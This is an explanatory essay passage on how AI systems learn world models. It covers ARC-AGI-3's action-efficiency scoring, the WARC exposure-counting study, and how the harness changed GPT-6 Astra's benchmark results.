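Training looks more useful when the labels are meaningful. After both were fine-tuned to report which player had more pieces, the transformer trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Predicting moves had therefore taught the first something useful about the board, even though its probe scores were no better than the untrained one's. Among the trained networks, those with better probe scores tended to do better on tasks like this one, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

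### Games with hidden rules

Unlike the networks in these experiments, which were given their examples, an agent in a new environment has to find its own. Ying and colleagues propose testing this ability with games whose rules, objects or goals are partly hidden, so that the player has to discover them. New levels of a familiar game would not be enough, because a system could reuse a model it already had.

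They also want the games to be easy for ordinary people to learn, which provides a human standard for comparison. The collection should be varied enough to require different kinds of model, including models of what other players want. They suggest continually generating new games, for example by changing the rules of existing ones, because a game stops being new once AI systems have trained on it.

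A researcher could measure learning by limiting the number of attempts, or by counting how many games a system needs to reach average human skill. Both measures depend on exploration and planning as well as modelling. AutumnBench, one of the examples in the proposal, partly separates these abilities. Players first explore a small grid world without rewards or goals. Then they fill in hidden parts of a scene, spot events that break the rules, and plan. In one world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink, and a player who has discovered this should notice when the balloon does something else.

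Ying and colleagues concede that a large reactive system with varied training might adapt surprisingly well without a world model, and they leave open whether it could match people. If it could, fast learning would be much weaker evidence for a world model. They therefore recommend examining how a system explores and what it represents internally, as well as how fast it learns.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

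The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a large set of such games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. There are no instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. Every game has at least six levels, which start easy and later combine several rules. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

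The score for a completed level compares the agent's actions with those of people:

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2$$

The human figure is the median number of actions among test players who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total includes levels the agent never completes.

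*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's earlier competition, equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. But an agent also uses actions to find the goal and carry out its plan. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so an agent can plan for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its action efficiency. This favours agents that can work out the results of an action without trying it.

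### Counting exposures to a rule

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same games to measure how fast a system learns the rules, separately from how well it plays. The paper counts experience separately for each mechanic, meaning a rule for how an action or interaction changes part of the game. For example, if a tile rotates any piece that lands on it, each rotation counts as one exposure. If rotations happen at steps 4, 9 and 15, a system that predicts the one at step 15 has had two exposures by then.

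The games are computer programs, so the researchers could log when each mechanic acted and which cells it changed. They did this for 69 mechanics in 20 games, using 279 recordings of human play. Each system followed the recordings and predicted every frame before seeing it, so all systems had the same experience and none could gain an advantage by exploring better.

Onoda and colleagues score only the cells that a mechanic changes, because copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of all cells right. A mechanic meets their criterion at the first exposure from which accuracy on it stays at or above 80% for the rest of the recording.

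Their own system, WARC, is a transformer with 35 million parameters. It trained on recordings of 16 or 17 other games, and takes 20 gradient steps after every move in the new game. They compared it with several alternatives:

- WARC without updates kept its weights fixed in the new game.
- WARC without pretraining started from random weights.
- Recurrent WARC carried its experience in a memory like that of Duan's agent, with fixed weights.
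- DreamerV3, an established type of world model, had both a recurrent memory and weight updates.
- A lookup method stored earlier moves and copied what had happened in the most similar surroundings.

| System | Accuracy over all exposures | Mechanics that reached the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | 69% | 81% |
| WARC without updates | 18% | 15% |
| WARC without pretraining | 35% | 49% |
| Recurrent WARC | 24% | 16% |
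| DreamerV3 | 26% | 9% |
| Lookup | 33% | 23% |

WARC learned half of the mechanics within about 80 exposures, and it needed both its earlier training and the weight updates to do so. The recurrent version did as well as WARC once it also updated its weights. Onoda and colleagues note that in-context learning tends to emerge after training on many environments, so 16 or 17 games may have been too few for a recurrent memory to learn the mechanics without weight updates.

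When WARC's training in the new game left out every move in which a chosen mechanic acted, its accuracy on that mechanic stayed close to that of WARC without updates. WARC therefore needed evidence about the particular mechanic to learn it, and general familiarity with the game was not enough.

WARC's predictions also extended to situations it hadn't seen. After 5 to 19 exposures, its accuracy was 92% for moves it had seen from the same place, 87% for moves from a new position and 77% for moves in a new direction. Its predictions for clicks depended more on memory, with 73% accuracy for repeated clicks and 36% for clicks on a new object. Some of the rules it learned were too broad. The first time a wall blocked a moving object, WARC often predicted that the object would go through. It left unchanged only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the version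 without updates.

In a separate experiment with a variant of WARC, a difference between networks appeared only after they trained on a new game. The networks had first trained on between 2 and 20 other games. Without practice in a new game, none of them predicted more than 3% of its frames exactly. After training on 1,000 moves, the network with 2 earlier games predicted 27% exactly and the one with 20 predicted 35%. The comparison used only one training run per network and five new games, but it fits the earlier evidence that variety in training favours learning over recognition.

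These results are only indirect evidence about selection for learning efficiency. WARC's designers pretrained it to predict accurately in familiar games, not to learn new ones quickly. Because this training explicitly targeted prediction, the experiment also can't show whether an agent trained only for reward would form such a model.

### A perfect predictor with a low score

Onoda and colleagues also used WARC to help an agent play. The agent recorded the states it visited and chose the action whose predicted result differed most from them. Over 1,000 actions per game, it scored 0.46 out of 100, compared with 0.15 for the same agent without predictions. On hidden games in an online competition, it scored 0.20.

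When the researchers replaced WARC with a perfect predictor, the score rose only to 1.39. The agent looked for novelty and had no model of the goal. When an action would have completed the level, the agent chose a different one 20% of the time. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacks a model of how the game responds.

### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of the harness

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the program that shows the game to a language model and carries out its choices. In the standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and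 compresses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

The news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and compressing the history made a large difference to Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

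A system with the same weights can therefore learn a game at very different speeds, depending on what information it keeps from one move to the next. It may score poorly because it worked out the rules but did not keep them.

### What the scores reveal about internal models

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI systems. It now finds that once the best systems work out a game's mechanics, they generally need about as many actions as people. It concludes that Astra builds causal world models efficiently, as the benchmark requires, but doesn't claim Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, no chance events and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

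Efficient play alone supports only the claim that a system acts as if it has a model. The method for recovering a model from an agent's choices needs many goals in the same environment, but each level has only one. Random play is unlikely to explain efficient play, because the designers checked that a million random steps would not complete any level after the first.

Prior practice is harder to exclude. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that frontier models may have trained on so many puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests that they hardly needed to adapt. In one case, Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The new benchmark's hidden games differ from the public ones, so it is difficult for a system to recognise a whole game, but it could still recognise individual mechanics from other games and learn only how they fit together.

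Astra's notes are more direct evidence of a world model than its score. ARC Prize describes them as compact symbolic world models. One recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. Another was a plan that listed, in order, the changes to make to coloured mechanisms. These are selected examples, though, and ARC Prize doesn't report testing whether changing a note changed Astra's actions. Bush and colleagues used that kind of intervention to show that their Sokoban agent acted on its internal plans.

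When it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze-like game with guards, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. This fits the fifth sense, planning with a world model, but much of the model is in code outside the network. ARC Prize therefore attributes these results to Astra and its tools together. Onoda's method of counting exposures could measure how quickly such a program becomes accurate, because the method can score anything that predicts the next frame.
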